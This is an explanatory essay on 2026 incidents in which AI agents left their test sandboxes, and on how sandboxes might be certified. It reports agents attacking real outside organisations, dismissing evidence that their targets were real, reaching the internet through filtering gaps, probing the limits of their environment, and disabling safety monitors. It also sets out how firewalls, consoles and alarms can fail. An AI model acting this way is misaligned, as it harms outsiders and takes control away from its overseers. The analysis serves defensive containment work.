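The failure rate also depends on which records are counted. Anthropic later discovered that its first search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January, which raised the total to seven runs. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further incident as serious. The larger denominator lowered the apparent failure rate nearly 3,000-fold, to one in 69 million, without any sandbox becoming safer.

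The runs also differed in model, task and network settings. BTW Media cites these differences in arguing that 141,006 is the scope of a review. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise against the same company, so they were not independent.

A more useful calculation separates the environment from the agent:

*P(attack on outsiders) = P(route open) × P(attack | route open)*

Anthropic's percentage mixes the two factors. The first depends on how carefully someone set up the network, and a different tester could make it zero or one. The second depends on the model and the task. In AISI's tests the route was always open, so its results give a rough idea of the second factor:

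| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall share is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's figure. The two are not strictly comparable, because AISI counted a wider range of actions and some of its agents reused accounts and files left by earlier agents. But the table shows how much the share can vary between models. A developer who used 0.004 per cent as the risk for its next model would be assuming that the model will behave like the old ones and that the new network will be open as often as the old ones were.

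### Instructions treated as a barrier

Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. This statement restricted nothing, and because it was false, it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. AISI named the networks its agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not tell them how they could use the open internet. It explained that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

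In July Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the model's conduct. In September it withdrew part of that judgement after rerunning the models from various points in the records. It concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

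The reruns suggest that instructions work on only some models. When Anthropic added hints that an attack was unauthorised, its older model Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

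On 23 October, AISI published its own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put models back into simulated versions of the July test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though less often. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the researchers also edited the model's record of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the rate of attacks did not fall.

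In Anthropic's separate analysis of the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns that started from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that the targets really were simulated, so a model that reasoned that it was attacking a simulation was right. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its conclusion were invalid. Their results still show that a tester can't count an instruction as a barrier. An instruction may reduce how often an agent tries to cross the boundary, but nobody knows by how much for the next model. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of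 whether they behave as expected".

### Late detection, and an alarm that did not stop the run

Most of these incidents went on for days or months before anyone understood them. The table also includes an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a government health-services portal. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Australian authorities found that no personal data was involved.

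| Incident | First known activity | When the organisation recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | About August | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, events leading to Hugging Face | 12 May | 19–20 July | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
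| OpenAI, second sandbox failure | 20 September | 20 September | 12 minutes |

The last incident happened after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of parts of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot. This appears to have caused little direct harm. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that OpenAI later wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

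The first assumption was false. The second held for this attempt, but only partly for earlier ones. When OpenAI looked back, it found other agents that had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. 凤凰网's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) adds that one of the company's monitoring systems did not cover this training environment.

Detection also failed to end the run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI's incident report. The alarm sounded about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful chatbot query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. A chatbot query does little damage in that time, but an agent that had stolen a password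 could have done much more.

OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would not resume training this one. According to Mediafax, it also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. That is a sounder design than the single service it relied on in July, if the blocks really are independent. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, infers from the incident that the earlier improvements were insufficient.

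Another kind of failure came in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases in which agents doing software work inside OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring. No outside organisation was affected, but a monitor is not a separate layer of protection if an agent has permission to change it.

### Ordinary errors or a new kind of problem?

Some of these failures would be familiar to any security engineer. Irregular's exercises had a connection that someone should have tested, AISI granted more access than the task needed, and OpenAI relied on a single product and did not follow up on a warning. Claude used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. On this view, developers mainly need to apply precautions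 that other industries already know.

OpenAI called its July incident a "warning shot" and argued that the problem was new because of the agents' capability. The agents found previously unknown flaws, divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. CyberScoop quotes the incident report's warning that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction". OpenAI also found that agents had probed the limits of their environment increasingly often during one training run, and that the training had rewarded this probing.

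Both views are partly right, but they fit different incidents. An offline network would have stopped Claude however capable it was, so Anthropic's incident was mostly an ordinary error. In OpenAI's July tests, a weaker agent would probably have got no further than the package service, so the flaw would have stayed hidden and the sandbox would still have had no recorded failures.

Difficult tasks gave agents more reason to cross the boundary in both companies' tests and in AISI's. OpenAI's July test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Claude went looking on the internet when it couldn't reach its fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. A persistent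 and capable agent given an impossible task may start looking for ways past the boundary, where a weak one would usually just fail.

AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models. That may have been correct at the time, but it became an error as the models improved, and AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough."

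## What would certifying an AI sandbox require?

If AISI had recorded which models its judgement about internet access covered, the approval would have ended when a stronger model arrived. An authority certifying a sandbox would need a similar record, the counterpart of a design basis, that states which agent the sandbox must hold and under what conditions.

### A design basis for an agent

The design basis for a reactor building lists pressures, temperatures and impacts. For a sandbox, it would have to specify:

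- the exact version of the model
- the tools, passwords and network services the agent can use
- how many copies run, for how long, and whether they can share discoveries
- which of the developer's safeguards are switched off
- the tasks, including any that are impossible within the rules
- what the agent may know about the sandbox's construction

The number of copies can matter as much as the model. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out during a run, a single run will almost certainly end without a breach. Over 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is

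*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 11%*

Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July, may do better still, because one can finish what another began.

A model's safeguards matter to certification because some tests deliberately remove them. OpenAI explained in August that lowering them lets testers measure what a model is capable of, which may differ from how it behaves in a public product. In such a test, the sandbox has to contain the model without help from the model's training. An authority could reasonably assume that no sandbox will have that help, much as the IAEA asks designers of new reactors to assume that the core melts.

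The model's ability is the hardest entry to fill in. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. Such tests give a lower bound on ability. The designer of a barrier needs an upper bound, which a failed attempt doesn't provide because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time.

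An authority could avoid estimating the model's ability by having the model attack the sandbox, much as CFM released a real fan blade inside a real engine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes continuous testing of this kind, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Unlike a fan blade, however, a model might recognise the test and try less hard.

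Training also makes certification harder because the model the sandbox must hold at the end of a run does not exist at the beginning. The developer could proceed in stages, as operators do when they bring a reactor up to power. It would periodically save a copy of the model, have that copy attack the sandbox, and continue training only if the attack failed. To gain some margin, it could give the copy ten times as long as an agent gets in training. Nobody knows how much future improvement that extra time would represent, so the margin would be much less certain than a reactor building's.

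Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls, and national bodies certify them. The laboratories rate the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. This scale was designed for human attackers, whose expertise is scarce and whose time is limited. A developer can run a thousand copies of an expert agent over a weekend, so an attack that the scale rates as difficult may be easy for agents inside a sandbox.

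### When would the approval lapse?

Approving a sandbox based on attacks by one model would provide little evidence that it could contain a stronger one, and a developer may learn only late that it has a stronger one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capability, the highest level in its internal framework, in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI no longer considered all of its sandboxes adequate, although they had not changed that week.

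A newer model can also be worse at staying within its instructions. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post that quotes the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. An authority therefore couldn't extend a certificate to a new version just because the old one had behaved well.

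The certificate would need a measurable trigger for "a stronger model". OpenAI has proposed that AI companies share a set of capability thresholds, and that each company prove its safeguards are adequate before its models cross one. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI wants to base these thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, because a new tool can make a model much better at escaping without changing how well it predicts text.

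Changes to the sandbox would also end the approval, but a developer who updates software every week can't apply for a new certificate each time. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by separating minor design changes from major ones. For a sandbox, the distinction could depend on whether a change affects the boundary. If the certificate already assumes that everything inside the agent's virtual machine is hostile, the developer can change the software there freely. A new firewall rule would require a new review, however minor it looked, because a single wrong setting can open a route out of the sandbox. Before each run, software could compare the current configuration with the approved one and block the run if they differed.

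### Reading the evidence by its weakest part

An authority would also need a rule for combining different kinds of evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), of Fujitsu Research of Europe, propose one in *AI Sandboxes*. They use "sandbox" broadly, to include driving simulators and robot test stands as well as environments for software agents. They ask what a test in a sandbox allows a developer to claim about the world outside it.

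They describe a sandbox by eight components:

*S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)*

In their example of a warehouse robot, *U* is the robot's controller and *E* is the model of the warehouse with a real gripper. The boundary, *B*, is a separated network and a guarded work area. The experimenters choose where to place objects and what delays to inject (*C*), and instruments record force and timing (*M*). A safety relay stops the robot if it presses too hard (*I*). The records form *A*, and *R* is the remaining risk, such as contact with people that the test did not represent.

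The boundary in this definition combines technical, physical, data, operational and governance controls, so it includes both firewalls and the procedure for giving someone a password. This broad definition would have been useful in the exercises that Irregular built for Anthropic, where the network was open partly because neither company had established who was responsible for closing it.

Singh and colleagues grade evidence on 15 measures, including how well the records capture what happened, whether someone else could repeat the test, how realistic the network and timing are, and whether the testers tried credible attacks. Another measure is containment, which a reviewer assesses by examining network diagrams, firewall rules, access records and tests of the emergency stop. The typical containment failure they list is a testbed that remains connected to real operations.

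Each measure receives a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. Strong containment requires a boundary and a means of intervention that someone has tested. A network that everyone believed was offline but nobody had checked could earn moderate at best. The reviewer treats unclear evidence as absent when deciding what the developer may claim.

The weakest-link rule then limits the whole claim to the lowest grade among the measures it needs:

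*L(D) = min e(d), taken over every measure d that claim D needs*

If a developer has strong evidence about its records and network but weak evidence about attacks, its claim that agents can't escape is weak. To strengthen the claim, the developer has to test better attacks, because more records would not help.

The authors apply the rule to four examples, without running new experiments:

| Test environment | Claim that goes too far | Weakest evidence | Grade | Narrower claim |
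|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | The car is safe in a city | Timing; transfer to real roads | Weak | The software handles the simulated scenarios |
| SWaT, a water-treatment testbed | The attack detector will protect another plant | Realism of attacks; transfer to another plant | Weak | The detector performs as recorded on this testbed |
| WebArena and ToolSandbox, for software agents | The agent can safely use real accounts | Containment with real accounts | Absent | The agent completes tasks with the sandbox's tools |
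| Simulated tasks for a robot arm | The robot is safe beside people | Contact forces; timing; attacks and faults | Weak | One controller compares with another on these tasks |

The agent example is the closest to the incidents of 2026. A high score may show that an agent can book a trip or answer customers on an imitation website, but it is not evidence about what the agent would do if it had a real password, or what would stop it.

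The rule prevents an abundance of easy evidence from hiding a gap, but it can be too generous. If a claim needs five independent supports, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 59 per cent. A reviewer who graded each support "strong" would still grade the claim strong. Singh and colleagues accept that the rule sets only a ceiling and that strong grades do not prove the supports are sufficient together. The result also depends on which measures the reviewer considers necessary, so Singh and colleagues derive these from the hazards and forbid anyone to drop a measure because its grade is inconvenient.

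### One claim, worked through

In one possible sandbox, agents work in virtual machines on a group of host computers. They install software from a package store, which holds copies that staff have loaded. An inner firewall blocks traffic leaving the group, and an outer firewall at the edge of the company's network blocks any that gets through. A log server records what the agents do, and administrators control everything from one console.

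The developer claims that no single compromised component gives access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) similarly requires that one compromise of a workload or supporting service should not open a route to the internet "by itself". This condition would have ruled out the reliance on a single package service in July.

To make the claim precise, let *Reach(K)* be every network an agent could contact if it controlled all the components in the set *K*, together with the passwords and permissions they hold. The claim is then

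*for every component k, the internet is not in Reach({k})*

Testers can check this directly by taking full control of one component, trying to contact a computer they own outside the sandbox, restoring the component, and moving on to the next. The imagined sandbox has six kinds of component (hosts, store, two firewalls, log server and console), so it needs six tests. Testing every pair would take 15 more.

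| Assumption | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The list of components is complete | A scan of the network, compared with the drawing | An unlisted server passes agents' requests to the internet |
| Each firewall is enough without the other | Testers open one completely and send traffic, then swap | Both run the same software, so one flaw opens both |
| No component controls both firewalls | A search for stored passwords; takeover of each component | The console can change the rules on both |
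| The package store can't call out | Testers control the store and try to send data | An automatic updater contacts its maker |
| The test attacks are as strong as the agents' would be | The same model attacks for longer than any real run | Training makes the model stronger |

The console defeater shows that the claim is false as it stands, because an agent that took over the console could open both firewalls. The developer would have to give each firewall its own console and administrators, then repeat the tests.

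If both firewalls run the same software, the claim may still be literally true, because the agent has to compromise two components, but it needs to discover only one flaw to do so. The number of separate discoveries the agent must make is a better measure of how hard it has to work than the number of components. The developer should therefore use different products and reword the claim as "no single flaw, stolen password or compromised component".

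If a server is unlisted, an agent may also be able to get out without compromising anything. OpenAI's agent did roughly this in September by using a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The developer should test this case separately, with every component working as intended. In the notation above, the internet must not be in *Reach(∅)*, where ∅ means that the agent controls no component.

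Once the developer has made these repairs, its evidence about the network and the records might be strong. If the attacking model had only a week, the evidence about attacks might be moderate, and the weakest-link rule would limit the claim to moderate. The claim would also not cover the possibility that an agent writes a program that an employee later runs on a laptop connected to the internet, which no firewall in the sandbox would prevent.

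The certificate should say in advance what would end it:

- The developer uses a stronger model, more copies or longer runs than the certificate lists.
- Someone changes a firewall, a console or the package store.
- Any unapproved traffic from the sandbox reaches the internet, even if it does no harm.
- Someone finds a single flaw that would open a route, in this sandbox or a similar one.
- The alarm or the emergency stop fails a routine test.

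Runs would then stop until the authority agreed to let them resume. In July, OpenAI made that decision alone.

### What developers and agencies now require

OpenAI tightened its published rules during the autumn. In August, the company required stronger isolation for programs written by models, and more separation from the internet for higher-risk work. By November, it had concluded that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. Its agents now work behind three barriers: a sandbox with few privileges, a virtual machine, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

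It also attacks these barriers with its own models. In guidelines of 28 September, it recommended running these attacks with model copies saved during training, and targeting every service a model could reach, including any stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, sorts the attacking models' findings into three groups: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. These findings are a good reason to treat a virtual machine as one component that may fail.

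The August rules also made monitoring more elaborate. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious signal. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, even if everybody followed the rules.

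The September guidelines added a rule that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese press account. That rule alone would not have stopped the run of 20 September, because an employee acknowledged the alert within three minutes. IT之家 later reported that OpenAI had built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. People still have to decide to use it, which may take far longer than 35 seconds.

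OpenAI has also changed who must agree to a run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run. Their performance reviews would consider the safety case and how they handled incidents. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the company recommended tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and that the guidelines do not cover models in use inside or outside the company.

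In September OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November it listed them among the processes it had introduced, and said a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. These are serious commitments, but OpenAI itself writes the rules, reviews the evidence and decides whether to continue.

Government agencies have published advice on the same problem. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own tests and the work that remained, and on 12 October it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for developers. On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) for organisations that test AI for cyber abilities, especially with the model's safeguards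 reduced. It advises testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, to use passwords that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or on the model's own safeguards. Most of this advice addresses mistakes that testers had made that year, but following it does not earn a certificate.

### Who could issue a certificate?

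No authority appears to certify AI sandboxes today. Singh and colleagues use "certification" only for formal attestation by a third party, so approval by a developer's own safety committee would not count. A developer could buy a firewall with a Common Criteria certificate, but the certificate would cover the firewall in a defined setting, not the sandbox around it.

Existing laws only partly cover training and testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. The company's risk process covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. A breach during training could be one of those cases, but neither law requires developers to get approval for their sandboxes.

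The EU act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials rather than containment systems. Companies use them to test products, and regulators use them to learn about those products. Singh and colleagues warn that people may mistake participation in one for technical validation.

Outside audits could go further, and Illinois plans to require them from 2028. California has legislated on AI auditors. An auditor can check a sandbox only if the audited duties cover internal training and testing, and a yearly audit would miss a setting that someone changed the following week. Audits would be more useful if auditors could also check the live network unannounced.

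Other initiatives impose no binding rules on sandboxes yet. Australia plans an AI regulator. In Britain, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, but the committee can only make recommendations to the government. According to the Associated Press, six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September that covers internal controls and an external auditor. Those controls could include sandboxes, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

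The American government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the centre would use. Knowing what a model can do would help an authority write the design basis, but testing the model does not test the barrier. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That body would have the necessary knowledge, but its founders would set the requirements for their own sandboxes.

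Several bodies could divide the work. An industry body could draft the standard, security laboratories could test the network, and a government institute could watch the developer's strongest model attack it. A regulator would decide whether to issue or withdraw the certificate, so the people who profit from a run would have no part in the final decision. AISI could fill the institute's role, but it also operates sandboxes, which someone else would have to certify.

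### Is engineering the wrong model?

Critics can argue that the comparison with reactors and aircraft implies a rigour that AI developers can't achieve. An engineer can calculate the stress in a steel wall from well-tested equations, but nobody has equations that predict what a new model will try. OpenAI itself doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

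This objection is strong against certifying the model's behaviour but weaker against certifying the barrier, because testers can establish whether a computer has a route to the internet without knowing what the agent will try to do. Engineers have also approved barriers without fully understanding the load, as the designers of the Mark I containment did. But they could discover the missing forces once, strengthen the supports, and rely on the water to behave the same way afterwards, whereas a developer cannot be sure that its next model will behave like the current one.

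Unlike steam, an agent also adapts to the barrier. Security engineers have long dealt with human attackers who do the same, and under the Common Criteria, an authority can certify a product against an adversary if it states how capable the adversary is. That capability is still difficult to state for an agent whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for certification. Review of the Clinch River reactor took 14 months, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A safety case written for one model could be out of date before anyone finished reviewing it. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safe autonomy and law at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases. They tie a safety case to "a given context", so a new model in an old sandbox needs a new argument, though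 much of the evidence about the sandbox's network might still apply.

Buhl and colleagues extend safety cases to development, which they define as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. A developer would then have to justify a training run before it had a product to release. This answers critics who regard safety cases as launch-day paperwork, but it worsens the problem of speed because a model changes throughout training.

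The shortage of independent experts may be the most immediate obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, relied on the same outside tester. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access. More people know how to check firewalls and passwords, so an authority could begin there. Attacking the sandbox with an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, which the authority would need a legal right to demand.

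Given these objections, a sandbox certificate is unlikely to deserve as much confidence as a fan case certificate any time soon. The parts of certification that already work are still worth keeping, such as testing each component's failure in turn and stating when an approval ends. People who judge a sandbox informally face the same unpredictable agent, and their assumptions are harder to find.

### The costs of delay

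Stricter containment has already slowed OpenAI's work. In August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. According to IT之家, the halt after the 20 September breach lasted 11 days.

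Monitoring continues to require computing power after work resumes. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, so a company with 1,000 processors running agents would need roughly 200 more to monitor them. A formal certificate would also require time from outside reviewers, who might need to test again after each important change.

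A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as costly for this reason, since it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI wants common rules so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. It has a commercial interest in rules that would also slow its rivals, but its argument still holds, because developers that don't need a certificate would gain time over those that do.

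Delay can also slow safety research, because researchers need to run a model to study how it behaves. When OpenAI moved its paused work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment projects. A certifying authority could likewise review such projects first. It would need to hold them to the same boundary as other work, because most of the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 were taking part in safety tests.
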